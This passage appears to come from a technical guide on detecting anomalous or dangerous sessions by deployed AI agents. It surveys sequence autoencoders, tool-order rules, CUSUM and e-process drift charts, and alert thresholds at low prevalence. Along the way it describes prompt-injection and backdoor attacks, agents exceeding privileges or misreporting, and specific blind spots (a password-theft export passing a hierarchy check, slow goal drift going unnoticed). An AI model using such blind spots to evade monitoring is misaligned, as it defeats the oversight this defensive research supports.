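A model can also use the whole history of a session to predict the next action. Cho and colleagues tested how much this helps on five collections, measuring the average surprisal per step in bits (1 bit is 0.69 nats). Using only the frequency of each action gave 2.44 bits. Adding the previous action reduced this to 0.93, and the best model, which also used the last several actions, reached 0.73. Neural networks that read the full sequence came within 0.05 bits of that model on logs with few kinds of action.

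The previous action therefore provides most of the information, and a longer history adds a little. But this is an average over all steps, so a rare case like the theft hardly affects it. An automaton that kept nearly every history as a separate state did worst, at 3.40 bits, because it had seen most of its tens of thousands of states only a few times.

A next-event model can represent several workflows because it predicts each action from the earlier ones, and the first few actions usually show which workflow the agent is in. It gives a valid but new order of actions a low probability rather than zero. A neural network may give a new order a higher probability if it resembles orders in the training data, but nobody can tell in advance which new orders will get one.

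### Autoencoders for whole sessions

Tool names don't show what the agent was trying to do. Text embeddings can capture some of this, and the simplest way to describe a session with them is to average the embeddings of its steps. Advani (2026) tried this first in *Trajectory Guard*. He took sessions from two public collections and asked GPT-5 to insert one to three steps that didn't belong, such as a search for new applications in the middle of a task about a phone contract. He then scored the averages with three standard detectors.

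The best detector reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.69, and the other two reached 0.55 and 0.53. The test set held 1,000 good sessions and 836 altered ones, so flagging every session would have scored 0.63, higher than two of the detectors. Averaging across steps hides a single odd step and discards the order, so "read, compress, send" gives the same result as "send, compress, read".

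Advani's final detector is an autoencoder that reads the steps in order. One network turns the task description into 128 numbers. A second, recurrent network reads the steps one at a time and summarises them in another 128 numbers, from which a decoder tries to rebuild the whole sequence. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

contrastive error + 0.5 × rebuilding error

The contrastive error falls when the numbers representing a task are closer to those of its own session than to those of other sessions. It trains the network to recognize whether the plan suits the task, while the reconstruction error trains it to recognize whether the steps form a plausible sequence. F1 was 0.82 with the contrastive error alone, 0.75 with the reconstruction error alone, and 0.92 with both.

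On the two collections, F1 was 0.88 and 0.94. The detector also flagged 86% of 3,802 sessions from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failed runs by groups of agents, which together cover both attacks and faults. Neither outside set contained normal sessions, so a program that flagged everything would have caught 100%. The detector does worse on longer sessions, with an F1 of 0.96 for two to five steps and 0.87 for 11 or more, because 128 numbers can't represent a long sequence in detail. This causes extra false alerts on long but valid sessions.

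An autoencoder has no list of workflows, so a new order of actions should produce a high reconstruction error whether or not it is valid. Sessions of each kind occupy their own region of the 128-number space. This arrangement has a weakness that Apartsin and Aperstein found in sensor data, where the network also reconstructed points between two regions well.

In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how serious this is by changing an agent after training. Their framework monitors multi-agent applications. One autoencoder takes 35 measurements of each agent's run, such as its duration, tokens and tool failures. Another takes embeddings of the language model's output, and a third combines the two. For each application, the team generated about 2,000 harmless runs and tested the detectors on 200 runs, half of them anomalous.

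The changed application was a trip planner. Before any changes, the detector flagged 25% of harmless runs. Rewording one agent's description without changing its meaning raised this to 27%, and giving the agents a tool for checking the weather raised it to 89%. After the weather tool was added, the detector also caught every anomalous run, but only because it was flagging almost everything.

Solomon and colleagues report that retraining takes about five minutes on a graphics processor. Collecting the data takes longer. The company would need less than a day to log 2,000 support sessions with the new tool and three days to log 2,000 exports. Meanwhile, it would have no usable detector of this kind.

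The team also compared its combined autoencoder with LogBERT, a neural network that learns the normal order of events by predicting hidden events from the rest of the log. The table gives averages over five training runs. A detector that flagged every run would have an F1 of 0.67.

| Problem | LogBERT, F1 | LogBERT, false-positive rate | Autoencoder, F1 | Autoencoder, false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
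| Hallucination (invented facts) | 0.32 | 41% | 0.73 | 12% |
| Bias | 0.64 | 87% | 0.66 | 33% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 0.67 | 72% | 0.80 | 24% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 0.96 | 5% | 0.94 | 6% |
| Poisoned database | 0.77 | 40% | 0.54 | 65% |

The first two problems are faults and the other three are attacks. LogBERT matched the autoencoder on the web-page attack because that attack sent the agent from one false link to the next, which changed the order of events. LogBERT did poorly on hallucination and bias, where the agent took its usual steps and only the text was wrong. The autoencoder's average false-positive rate was 27%, which would give the company nearly 27,000 false alerts a month.

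### Rules over the order of tools

Some agents follow the same general workflow each time but vary the details. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinic's agent that looks up a patient's symptoms, asks which departments to recommend, and then fetches a checklist from each department. For a patient with a sore ankle and anxiety, the agent may fetch either the orthopaedic or the psychiatric checklist first. A detector that uses a table of sequences would need examples of both orders, but one that uses a hierarchy of tools would need fewer examples.

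The program gives each tool a level, starting from the earliest position where it appears in any normal session. If two tools appear in either order, the program puts them on the same level and treats them as interchangeable. It then splits each session into units with one tool per level, such as symptoms, recommendation, orthopaedics. A language model summarises the arguments in similar units as rules, such as "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

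A new session has to pass two checks. The program must have encountered each of its units before, and a language model must judge that the arguments satisfy the rule for that unit. A valid session passes the first check if it visits known departments in a new order, but fails it if it uses a new tool.

Liu and colleagues built a test set for the clinic and another for a procurement agent, each with 1,300 normal sessions and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal sessions used tools in an unseen order because of a malicious request or tool response. The other half used a familiar order with the wrong content, such as a psychiatric referral for back pain. The abnormal sessions therefore include both attacks and what a clinic would regard as faults. In the table, the same language model either judges sessions by itself or works as part of the method.

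| Model | Clinic, alone (F1) | Clinic, with the method (F1) | Procurement, alone (F1) | Procurement, with the method (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The published figures imply that the two larger models had false-positive rates of 3% to 8% and that half of the tested sessions were abnormal, which makes precision look far better than it would be in real use. The hierarchy contributed more than the rules. Removing the hierarchy lowered F1 on the clinic data from 0.95 to 0.50 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.97 to 0.76 with DeepSeek-V3, while removing the rules lowered it to 0.89 and 0.91.

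The team then tried the method on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities, which normally works through five stages. Security staff hid instructions in a configuration file in a public code repository. After fetching the file, the agent swapped the last two stages, writing its report before running its checks. The method caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies in the order of stages. This test is the closest of these to real use, but the study gives no false-positive rate for it.

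A rare workflow, such as a backup, can change the hierarchy so that an attack passes the first check. Compression is normally the third step of an export, but in a backup it is the second. Under the published procedure, this moves `compress_file` up to the same level as `read_customers`. The program then splits an ordinary export into two units, (`read_secret`, `read_customers`, `send_mail`) and (`read_secret`, `compress_file`, `send_mail`). The second unit is the same sequence as the password theft, so the theft passes the first check, which it would fail if the log contained no backups.

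Repetition causes a similar problem. If a session calls read_secret again for a second export, every tool in between rises to the top level and any order becomes acceptable. The company would have to split such sessions into single exports first.

The language model might still detect the theft by checking the arguments. But its instructions are to accept two sets of conditions if at least one item in each is similar, and to ignore extra items. So an export file containing both the requested records and the password might pass.

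### What labelled failures add

The methods above learn mainly from normal sessions, though Advani used examples of anomalies to choose an alert threshold, as did Solomon and colleagues. Cho and colleagues went further and trained a classifier on runs labelled as successes or failures. For each run, the classifier received the mean and maximum surprisal, three related measures, and statistics for each state of the automaton, such as how often the agent visited it and how many errors occurred there.

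Replay fitness alone had an AUROC of about 0.50, because failed runs use the same transitions as successful ones. The trained classifier reached 0.94 on customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, 0.90 on web tasks and 0.80 on coding tasks. In one comparison on the coding tasks, it scored 0.81 with the automaton's figures and 0.79 with simpler descriptions of the sequence, so the labels seem to have contributed much more than the automaton there. The labels are also partly specific to one model, since the average AUROC on customer-service tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.79 when the team trained on one language model's runs and tested on another's.

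Most of these labels record faults, but those in ATBench, a collection of 1,000 agent runs, mark each run as safe or unsafe, in roughly equal numbers. The classifier reached 0.89 on ATBench after training on about 400 unsafe runs. At ten dangerous sessions a month, the company would need at least 40 months to collect that many. It could start with a public collection instead, but those runs come from different agents with different tools.

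### Looping agents

Many of the anomalies these detectors find most easily are loops, in which an agent repeats the same few actions without making progress. Cho and colleagues built a simple monitor that stops a coding agent when it repeats itself too much. On average, it triggered about a third of the way through a run, and its F1 for predicting failure was 0.904. But 84% of the runs failed, so stopping every run would have scored 0.914. The same kind of information ranked failing runs above successful ones with an AUROC of 0.66.

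A loop wastes money and may annoy a customer, but it seldom does serious harm unless the repeated action is harmful, such as sending mail. Dangerous sessions can stand out much less. Solomon and colleagues tested three attacks delivered through the user's request on the same trip planner, with the same threshold. The combined autoencoder caught every run of the attack that exhausted the agent with repeated work. It caught 88% of runs in which the attacker fed the agent false information, and 64% of runs with a backdoor, an instruction that changed the agent's behaviour only under a certain condition. The password theft stands out even less, since it takes one step fewer than an ordinary export.

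The company should therefore count loops separately when it tests a sequence detector. If it plants 10 loops and 10 thefts and the detector catches 10 of the 20, the recall is 50% whether it found all the loops or all the thefts.

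## Detecting slow changes across many sessions

The detectors described so far look for a single odd action or session. A small, persistent change can do harm without producing either. Suppose the support agent starts to look up slightly more than it needs, so that a typical ticket takes 6.3 customer records instead of 5.0. On the log scale, the mean rises by half a standard deviation, from 0.7 to 0.8. Six records is an ordinary count for a ticket, so a reviewer who opened one of these sessions would find nothing wrong. But over a month of 80,000 support sessions, the agent would make more than 100,000 unnecessary reads. To detect this, the company has to add up evidence across sessions.

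### Adding up small deviations

The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 and which factories use to monitor production. The company first expresses each session as z, the number of standard deviations above the normal mean. It then updates a running sum:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), starting from C₀ = 0

The chart raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit h. It subtracts a small allowance k at every session so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, gives the best allowance as half the shift the chart should detect, which is 0.25 here. The chart also resets negative sums to zero. Otherwise, a long run of low counts would push the sum far below zero and delay the alarm when counts later rose.

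| Records read | z | Sum after the session |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 1.27 | 1.16 |
| 4 | −0.49 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects falls. The company might want this second sum because an agent that stops looking up records may be inventing its answers.

### Delay and false alarms

Engineers judge such a chart by its average run length, the average number of sessions before an alarm. This should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use an approximation by Siegmund:

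average run length = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) ÷ 2Δ²

Here Δ is the shift in standard deviations minus k, and b is h + 1.166. If Δ is 0, the run length is b². With an allowance k of 0.25 and a limit h of 10 standard deviations, b is 11.166. If nothing has changed, Δ is −0.25 and the chart gives one false alarm in about 2,070 sessions on average. After the shift to 6.3 records, Δ is 0.25 and the average delay is about 37 sessions.

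The last column of the next table shows a detector that scores each session separately and flags any session scoring more than 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, a threshold that gives false alarms equally often.

| Typical records read | Shift in standard deviations | Sessions to an alarm, CUSUM | Sessions to an alarm, single-session threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0 | 2,070 | 2,070 |
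| 5.6 | 0.25 | 125 | 870 |
| 6.3 | 0.5 | 37 | 390 |
| 7.9 | 1 | 14 | 93 |
| 12.6 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 20.0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

CUSUM is about ten times as fast for the half-deviation shift but has no advantage for very large ones.

At roughly 110 support sessions an hour, one false alarm in 2,070 sessions would still mean about 39 a month. Raising the limit to 20 reduces this to about one every four months and increases the detection delay to 77 sessions. The extra delay is about 20 minutes, so the company should probably choose the higher limit.

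These figures assume that z follows a bell curve, that sessions are independent, and that the company knows the mean of z for normal sessions. A mean estimated from only 100 sessions could easily be 0.1 standard deviations too low. Normal sessions would then score slightly too high on average, and a chart with a limit of 10 would give a false alarm about every 540 sessions. For data that don't follow a bell curve, *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (2019) applies CUSUM to scores based on each value's rank.

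The mean also has to stay fixed. Suppose the agent's reads rise gradually by half a standard deviation over 10,000 support sessions, or about four days. A running average with λ = 0.01 would never lag by more than about 0.005 standard deviations, so a chart that used it as the mean would not show the increase.

### One catastrophic action

CUSUM is poor at detecting a single terrible session. Session A, which reads 63 records, has a z of 5.5 and adds 5.25 to the sum. With a limit of 10, this triggers an alarm only if the sum is already above 4.75, which happens less than a tenth of the time in normal operation. The allowance then lowers the sum by an average of 0.25 per session, so session A's contribution is gone after about 20 more sessions. Session B adds 11.25, enough to pass a limit of 10 but not one of 20. Deleting a backup doesn't change the sum.

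The sum also can't distinguish one extreme session from dozens of slightly high ones. The company can fix this by capping each z at 3 in the chart, so that no single session adds more than 2.75. It can leave sessions A and B to a detector that scores each action or session as it arrives.

### Changes in the mix of work

The example so far covers only support sessions. If the company charted all its sessions together, the mean would be 1.16 and the standard deviation 0.94. If exports then rose from 20% to 40% of sessions at the end of a quarter, the mean would rise to 1.62, a shift of about half a standard deviation. The chart would probably raise an alarm within a few dozen sessions, even though the individual support sessions and exports were as normal as before. The same chart would barely respond to the extra reads on support tickets, because they shift the overall mean by only 0.08, less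 than a tenth of a standard deviation.

A separate chart for each task solves both problems, and another chart can track the share of sessions that are exports. The mix of sessions can also change within a task. If the company starts to advertise family accounts, it will get more tickets involving several customers, and the support chart will rise just as it would if the agent were misusing its access.

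Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists many other causes of a shift in a deployed system, including new users, new documents to search, model updates and hostile use. Xie also notes that successive interactions depend on one another. After a billing error, for example, hundreds of similar tickets may arrive together, and a chart designed for independent sessions will give more false alarms than the formula predicts. An alarm is therefore only a reason to look for the cause, and if the cause is legitimate, the company may have to retrain its baseline.

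### Testing again after every record

Many teams skip CUSUM and repeat an ordinary statistical test as new data arrive. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the company tested each day's support sessions separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Testing after every record creates even more opportunities for a false alarm, although these tests aren't independent because consecutive ones share most of their data.

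An e-process avoids this by measuring evidence as winnings in a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The company starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each session by

1 + λ(x − m)

where x is the session's value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, m is the normal mean of x, and λ is the stake (a different quantity from the λ of a running average). The company may choose a new stake each time, but only from past sessions, and the stake must be small enough that wealth can't become negative. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so no choice of stakes can be expected to make money. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α to at most α. With α at 5%, the company can check after every session, forever, and raise an alarm at a wealth of 20.

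For support sessions, x could be the log count divided by 5, with a normal mean of 0.14. With a stake of 5, a session that reads 6.3 records multiplies wealth by 1.1, and one that reads four multiplies it by 0.9. If the drift began on the first day, wealth would reach 20 after about 40 sessions. If 1,000 ordinary sessions came first, wealth at the same stake would fall to about a billionth of its starting value, and the alarm would come about 300 sessions after the drift began. Stakes that shrink when there is no evidence of change lose less. But *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that methods which limit the chance of any false alarm often take longer to detect a change.

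*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) deals with the lost wealth by starting a new bet at every record. The detector tracks either the wealth of the most successful bet or the total wealth of all the bets. Raising an alarm when this value reaches 1/α guarantees an average of at least 1/α records before a false alarm, without assuming that the data follow a bell curve.

CUSUM is closely related to this betting method. For data that follow a bell curve and a target shift of half a standard deviation, the CUSUM sum is twice the logarithm of the wealth from the most successful bet. A limit of 10 therefore corresponds to a wealth of e⁵, or about 148. This guarantees an average of only 148 sessions between false alarms, while Siegmund's approximation puts the average at 2,070. To guarantee 2,070, the company would have to raise the limit to 15.3, and detecting the shift would then take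 58 sessions instead of 37.

The guarantee also requires the exact value of m, the normal mean. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from a sample instead, which makes the guarantee approximate. In the paper's tests, samples as small as 30 were enough to control false alarms.

### A comparison on unchanged streams

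*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how much repeated testing matters in practice. The study monitored not agent actions but evaluation pipelines, in which one language model (the judge) grades the output of another. A change in the judge can look like a change in the product, so Li had the judge regularly grade the same 200 answers, which people had already graded, and tracked the gap between its grades and theirs.

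Li tested three detectors on the same grades, which came from 60 streams of assistant answers and 60 of summaries. The first was a rolling z-test at the 5% level, repeated after every new grade, which Li describes as standard industry practice. The second was Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, with a threshold calibrated on 60 unchanged streams. The third was an e-process. Each table cell gives the result for answers first, then for summaries.

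| | Repeated z-test | Page–Hinkley | E-process |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on unchanged streams | 75%, 67% | 8%, 3% | 3%, 3% |
| Detected an update of the judge model | 73%, 83% | 8%, 40% | 97%, 83% |
| Detected a stricter grading prompt | 73%, 83% | 65%, 100% | 97%, 100% |

The z-test raised an alarm on every stream that contained a change, but in 16 of the 60 answer streams and 10 of the 60 summary streams, it did so before the change happened. The e-process was slower, with a median delay of about 500 items after the model update, compared with 130 to 170 for the z-test.

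Li designed the e-process monitor, and a z-test with a calibrated threshold would have raised far fewer false alarms on unchanged streams. The exact percentages also depend on how long each stream runs. But the cause isn't specific to judges, so a company that repeats an uncorrected test on its agent logs should expect the same kind of increase in false alarms.

### Drift in one part of the fleet

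Li also simulated a fall in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the mild version, whether it sent 10%, 20% or 30% of items to the more expensive judge. Separate monitors for each topic detected it when they sent the same percentages.

A pooled chart could miss drift in one of the company's 20 copies of the agent, perhaps caused by a faulty update. A shift of half a standard deviation in one copy moves the mean of all support sessions by only 0.025 standard deviations. With a limit of 10, the pooled chart would raise an alarm about once every 1,440 sessions instead of once every 2,070, a difference nobody would notice. A chart for that copy alone would detect the shift after an average of 37 of its sessions, or about seven hours. Twenty separate charts would also give no more false alarms in total than one pooled chart with the same limit, because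 each receives a twentieth of the sessions.

### Drift within one session

CUSUM can also run inside a single session, updating after each action. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* describes a monitor that does this. A small network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts the features of the next step, and the size of its error measures how surprising that step is. The monitor keeps separate CUSUMs for the step's text, the model's uncertainty and the details of the action. It raises an alarm when the largest of the three passes a threshold set using other healthy runs.

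The baselines included recurrent neural networks and several detectors that score steps without a running sum, one of which used the Mahalanobis distance. On 1,002 runs with injected failures, the CUSUM monitor's advantage over the Mahalanobis detector depended on how many steps were left after the failure began.

| Steps left after the failure began | Extra share of failures caught by the CUSUM monitor |
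|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 points |
| 9 or more | 40 points |

On two collections of short runs, a Mahalanobis distance on the change between steps ranked failures better than the CUSUM monitor, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.67 compared with 0.78 and 0.56 for CUSUM. The company's sessions average five actions, so a CUSUM inside each session would have few actions to accumulate over.

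Most of the injected problems were faults, such as loops and corrupted documents. The test closest to dangerous actions used ATBench, where the monitor caught 31% of unsafe runs. It caught 51% of runs in which the agent used excessive privileges, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information. The monitor needs recalibration for each deployment. With thresholds from one language model, it flagged 75% of healthy runs by another and distinguished failures from healthy runs little better than chance (an AUROC of 0.53). Recalibrating it on the second model raised the AUROC to 0.89.

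In a separate comparison, simple checks, such as recomputing a total from the tool results, caught 60% of failures with no false positives in 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of the healthy runs.

The monitor missed slow goal drift, even though CUSUM is meant to add up small changes. Every other monitor of step-by-step surprise in the study missed it too, probably because the network predicts each step from the steps just before it. If the agent moves away from its task gradually, each step is easy to predict, so the surprise stays low and CUSUM has little to add up.

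Single sessions may also contain too little data. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran 100-turn conversations in which a model had to track a budget or a stock of goods. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, while measures such as answer consistency fell much less. None of the five calibrated detectors, including CUSUM, gave early warning consistently across models, and a simulation showed that one such conversation could reveal only very large drops. This supports using one value per session and adding up the evidence across sessions.

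### Clock time and action counts

All the charts above advance one step per session or action, however much time has passed. Other monitors keep a score that rises after bad events and decays with a half-life measured in seconds. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) shows how such a monitor can fail when its half-life doesn't match the agent's pace.

Modgil replayed 20 runs by coding agents through a monitor that models an agent's frustration as a score. The score rises after events such as errors and decays with a half-life of 150 seconds. The alarm is on whenever the score is at or above 0.7. The replays changed only the time between actions.

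| Seconds between actions | Runs that reached the threshold | Runs with a nearly constant alarm afterwards | Median alarms per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 | 17 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simpler monitor from the same study shows why. Each failed action adds 0.15 to a score with the same half-life and threshold. If actions come a second apart, the score loses less than 0.5% between them, so even one failure in five eventually pushes it to its maximum and keeps it there. At one action a minute, the score loses 24% between actions, so even if every action failed, it would level off at 0.62, below the threshold. A CUSUM that counted failures per action gave the same alarms at every interval.

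The gaps between actions in the company's ticket log are 4, 3, 6 and 16 seconds, within the range where the monitor's behaviour changes fastest. A slower database or a new approval step could stop the monitor from raising alerts even if the agent's actions stayed the same.

Modgil also timed five real runs and found a median gap of 1.5 seconds, well within the range that causes constant alarms. Those runs used a small, fast model on small projects, and according to a correction to the paper, agents in a production system were slower. Raising an alarm only when the score first crosses the threshold, and not again until it has dropped below 0.5, reduced the constant alarms to at most three per run. This doesn't help at a slow pace, where the score never reaches the threshold.

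A count of actions doesn't measure time. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) makes this point about rules that limit the age of information, which need timestamps rather than step counts. For the company, a delay of 37 sessions means 20 minutes of support work but 11 days of audits, at 100 audits a month. A per-action CUSUM also treats 1,000 mails sent in a minute the same as 1,000 sent over a week, so the company needs a separate limit on mails per minute to stop bursts.

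## Setting the alert threshold when dangerous actions are rare

Every detector described so far produces a score or a running sum, and the company has to decide how high that number must be before a reviewer gets an alert. When only ten of 100,000 sessions are dangerous, precision depends far more on the false-positive rate than on recall.

### Precision at low prevalence

Let N be the number of sessions, π the prevalence, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. The detector flags N × π × R dangerous sessions and N × (1 − π) × F harmless ones. Precision is the dangerous share of these alerts, so N cancels out:

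precision = πR ÷ (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 1%. The company gets 10 × 0.8 = 8 true alerts and 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false ones. Precision is 8 ÷ 1,008, or 0.8%, so reviewers open about 125 false alerts for every real one. Catching all ten dangerous sessions at the same false-positive rate would raise precision only to 1.0%.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a month | Precision at 80% recall |
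|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 44% |
| 0.008% | 8 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 89% |

To reach 50% precision, the company must have no more false alerts than true ones, so it can flag only about one harmless session in 12,500. The table holds recall at 80%, but a threshold high enough to flag so few harmless sessions would usually miss more dangerous ones too.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this argument to computer security. He imagined a small network that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. Even with perfect recall, a false-positive rate of 0.001% gives a precision of only 66%. If recall drops to 70%, precision drops to 58%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, precision is at most about 2%. Axelsson expected the problem to get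 worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. The company's precision would also fall if its harmless sessions doubled and its dangerous ones didn't.

He also argued that operators would learn to ignore a detector whose alarms are usually false, even if they had time to check every one. His evidence came from studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, because he knew of no similar experiments in computer security.

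The false-positive rate also depends on whether the detector scores actions or sessions. If it flags 1% of harmless actions and each session has five actions, it could flag up to 5% of harmless sessions. The company should therefore measure the rate in the unit that reviewers open.

### Two tests on agents

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for silent failures, in which an agent leaves a task unfinished but reports no error. Their detector reads the model's activations, the internal numbers that a language model computes, just before each step. It compares them with the activations from trusted runs, which are runs known to have succeeded:

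zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ) ÷ σ‖ ÷ √d

Here hₜ is the list of d activations at step t, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations over the trusted runs. A run's score is its highest zₜ. A combined version adds whether any tool returned an error and how far the run's text embedding lies from those of trusted runs, each standardised on the trusted runs. The threshold is a quantile of the trusted runs' scores.

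The pair tested the combined version on 165 simulated customer-service runs for an airline and a shop. Precision in the test was about 98% because 144 of these runs failed. They then recalculated precision for failure rates closer to those in real use. The last column below shows the result of the same formula for the company's prevalence.

| False-positive rate | Recall | Precision at 5% failures | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.01% |
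|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.576 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.632 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |

These figures rest on only 21 successful runs. At the 10% setting, the detector flagged two of them, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. If 5% of runs fail, precision could then be anywhere from about 10% to over 70%. The failures were also faults rather than dangerous actions. Still, it follows from the arithmetic that precision is low when failures are rare, and Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review.

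On a larger set of 660 runs, activations alone had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for transcript length and 0.551 for text embeddings. This suggests that data from inside the model can help, although token surprisal added nothing in the earlier test of agent failures. A company that rents its model from a supplier usually cannot access the activations.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict an unethical action from the harmless-looking steps before it. The monitors were mostly language models rather than anomaly detectors. The paper reports precision at a prevalence of 8%, roughly the share of real users' queries that are malicious. The paper describes this figure as only a stand-in for how often agents misbehave.

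| Monitor | Unethical cases missed | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 31.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62.1% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% |

None of the seven models in the main comparison, including two reasoning versions of the Qwen models, met the benchmark's standard of a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%. GPT-5-mini met it in two of five subject areas, but it had also generated the test cases.

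A monitor with 89% precision at a prevalence of 8% would have a precision of about 0.9% at the company's prevalence. Even GPT-5.4's perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would work when dangerous actions are this rare, because the test contained at most 1,000 ethical cases. A monitor with an actual false-positive rate of 0.3% could easily flag none of them, but its precision at the company's prevalence would be about 2%.

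### Quantiles, budgets and costs

A fixed quantile is the simplest way to set a threshold. The company scores a set of clean sessions, which it has good reason to think are harmless, and picks the score that only a chosen share of them exceed. This controls the false-positive rate as long as normal behaviour doesn't change. Hyndman and Frazier recommend having at least ten clean sessions beyond the threshold for a simple count, so a rate of 0.008% requires about 125,000 clean sessions.

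Last month's unreviewed log is a risky substitute. Suppose it contains ten dangerous sessions, and they have the ten highest scores. A threshold set so that only eight sessions reach it would then equal a dangerous session's score, and next month the detector would miss any similar session that scored slightly lower. A threshold set at the top 1% would hardly change, because the ten are few among the 1,000 sessions that reach it.

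A daily alert budget avoids the need for clean data. If reviewers can open 20 sessions a day, the company sends them the 20 with the highest scores. This is about 600 alerts a month, or 0.6% of sessions. With 10 dangerous sessions a month, precision can't exceed 10 ÷ 600, or 1.7%. Naagarajan and Streif recommend setting the threshold by how many alerts a team can handle. But reviewers get 20 alerts whether a day has no dangerous sessions or 40. The company also can't rank a day's sessions until the day is over. To send alerts during the day, it could use the threshold that would have produced 20 alerts a day over the past few weeks.

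Expected cost gives a reason for choosing one budget over another. The company should review a session if

probability that it is dangerous × loss that a review would prevent > cost of the review

Suppose a review costs £10 and catching a dangerous session prevents a loss of £20,000 on average. The company should then review any session with more than a 1-in-2,000 chance of being dangerous. By this standard, even the detector with 0.8% precision is worthwhile, since reviewing its 1,008 alerts costs about £10,000 and prevents losses of £160,000. But 0.8% is an average across all the alerts, and some of the lowest-scoring ones may not be worth reviewing because their chance of being dangerous is below 1 in 2,000.

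To use the rule, the company has to turn scores into probabilities. Before a session is scored, the odds that it is dangerous are 1 to 9,999, so the probability reaches 1 in 2,000 when its score is about five times as common among dangerous sessions as among harmless ones. Estimating that ratio takes scores from many dangerous sessions as well as harmless ones, and the company sees at most ten dangerous sessions a month.

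All of these methods need a score with enough distinct values to rank sessions. Naagarajan and Streif also asked a language model to rate how likely each of the 660 runs was to have failed, from 0 to 100. The model gave 640 runs a rating of 100, including all 64 successful ones, so no threshold on these ratings could have separated failed runs from successful ones.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns a score into a rank. The company sets aside n clean sessions that it didn't use to build the baseline and scores them all. For each new session, it calculates:

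p = (1 + number of held-out sessions that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

If four of 9,999 held-out sessions score at least as high as the new one, p is 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.05%. If the new session is harmless and comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the chance that its p-value is α or lower is at most α. This holds for any distribution and any detector, but a poor detector will give dangerous sessions p-values like those of harmless ones.

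With n held-out sessions, the lowest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a threshold of 0.008% requires at least 12,499 of them. With exactly that many, the company would flag only sessions that score higher than every held-out session. The guaranteed false-positive rate is an average over possible held-out samples, and any particular sample of this size has a 5% chance of producing a rate above 0.024%, three times the target. A stable rate requires roughly 125,000 sessions, as many as estimating a fixed quantile does.

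P-values also allow the company to aim for a precision without knowing the prevalence. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, it sorts the month's m p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which

kth lowest p-value ≤ k × q ÷ m

It then reviews those k sessions. The value q is the largest share of false alerts it will accept on average. With q at 50% and 100,000 sessions, the limit for the 16th-lowest p-value is 0.008%. Harmless sessions alone should produce about eight p-values that low, so if 16 sessions have them, about half are probably dangerous.

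The guarantee fails if normal work changes after the company has collected the held-out sessions, because many harmless sessions will then have low p-values.

### Extreme-value thresholds

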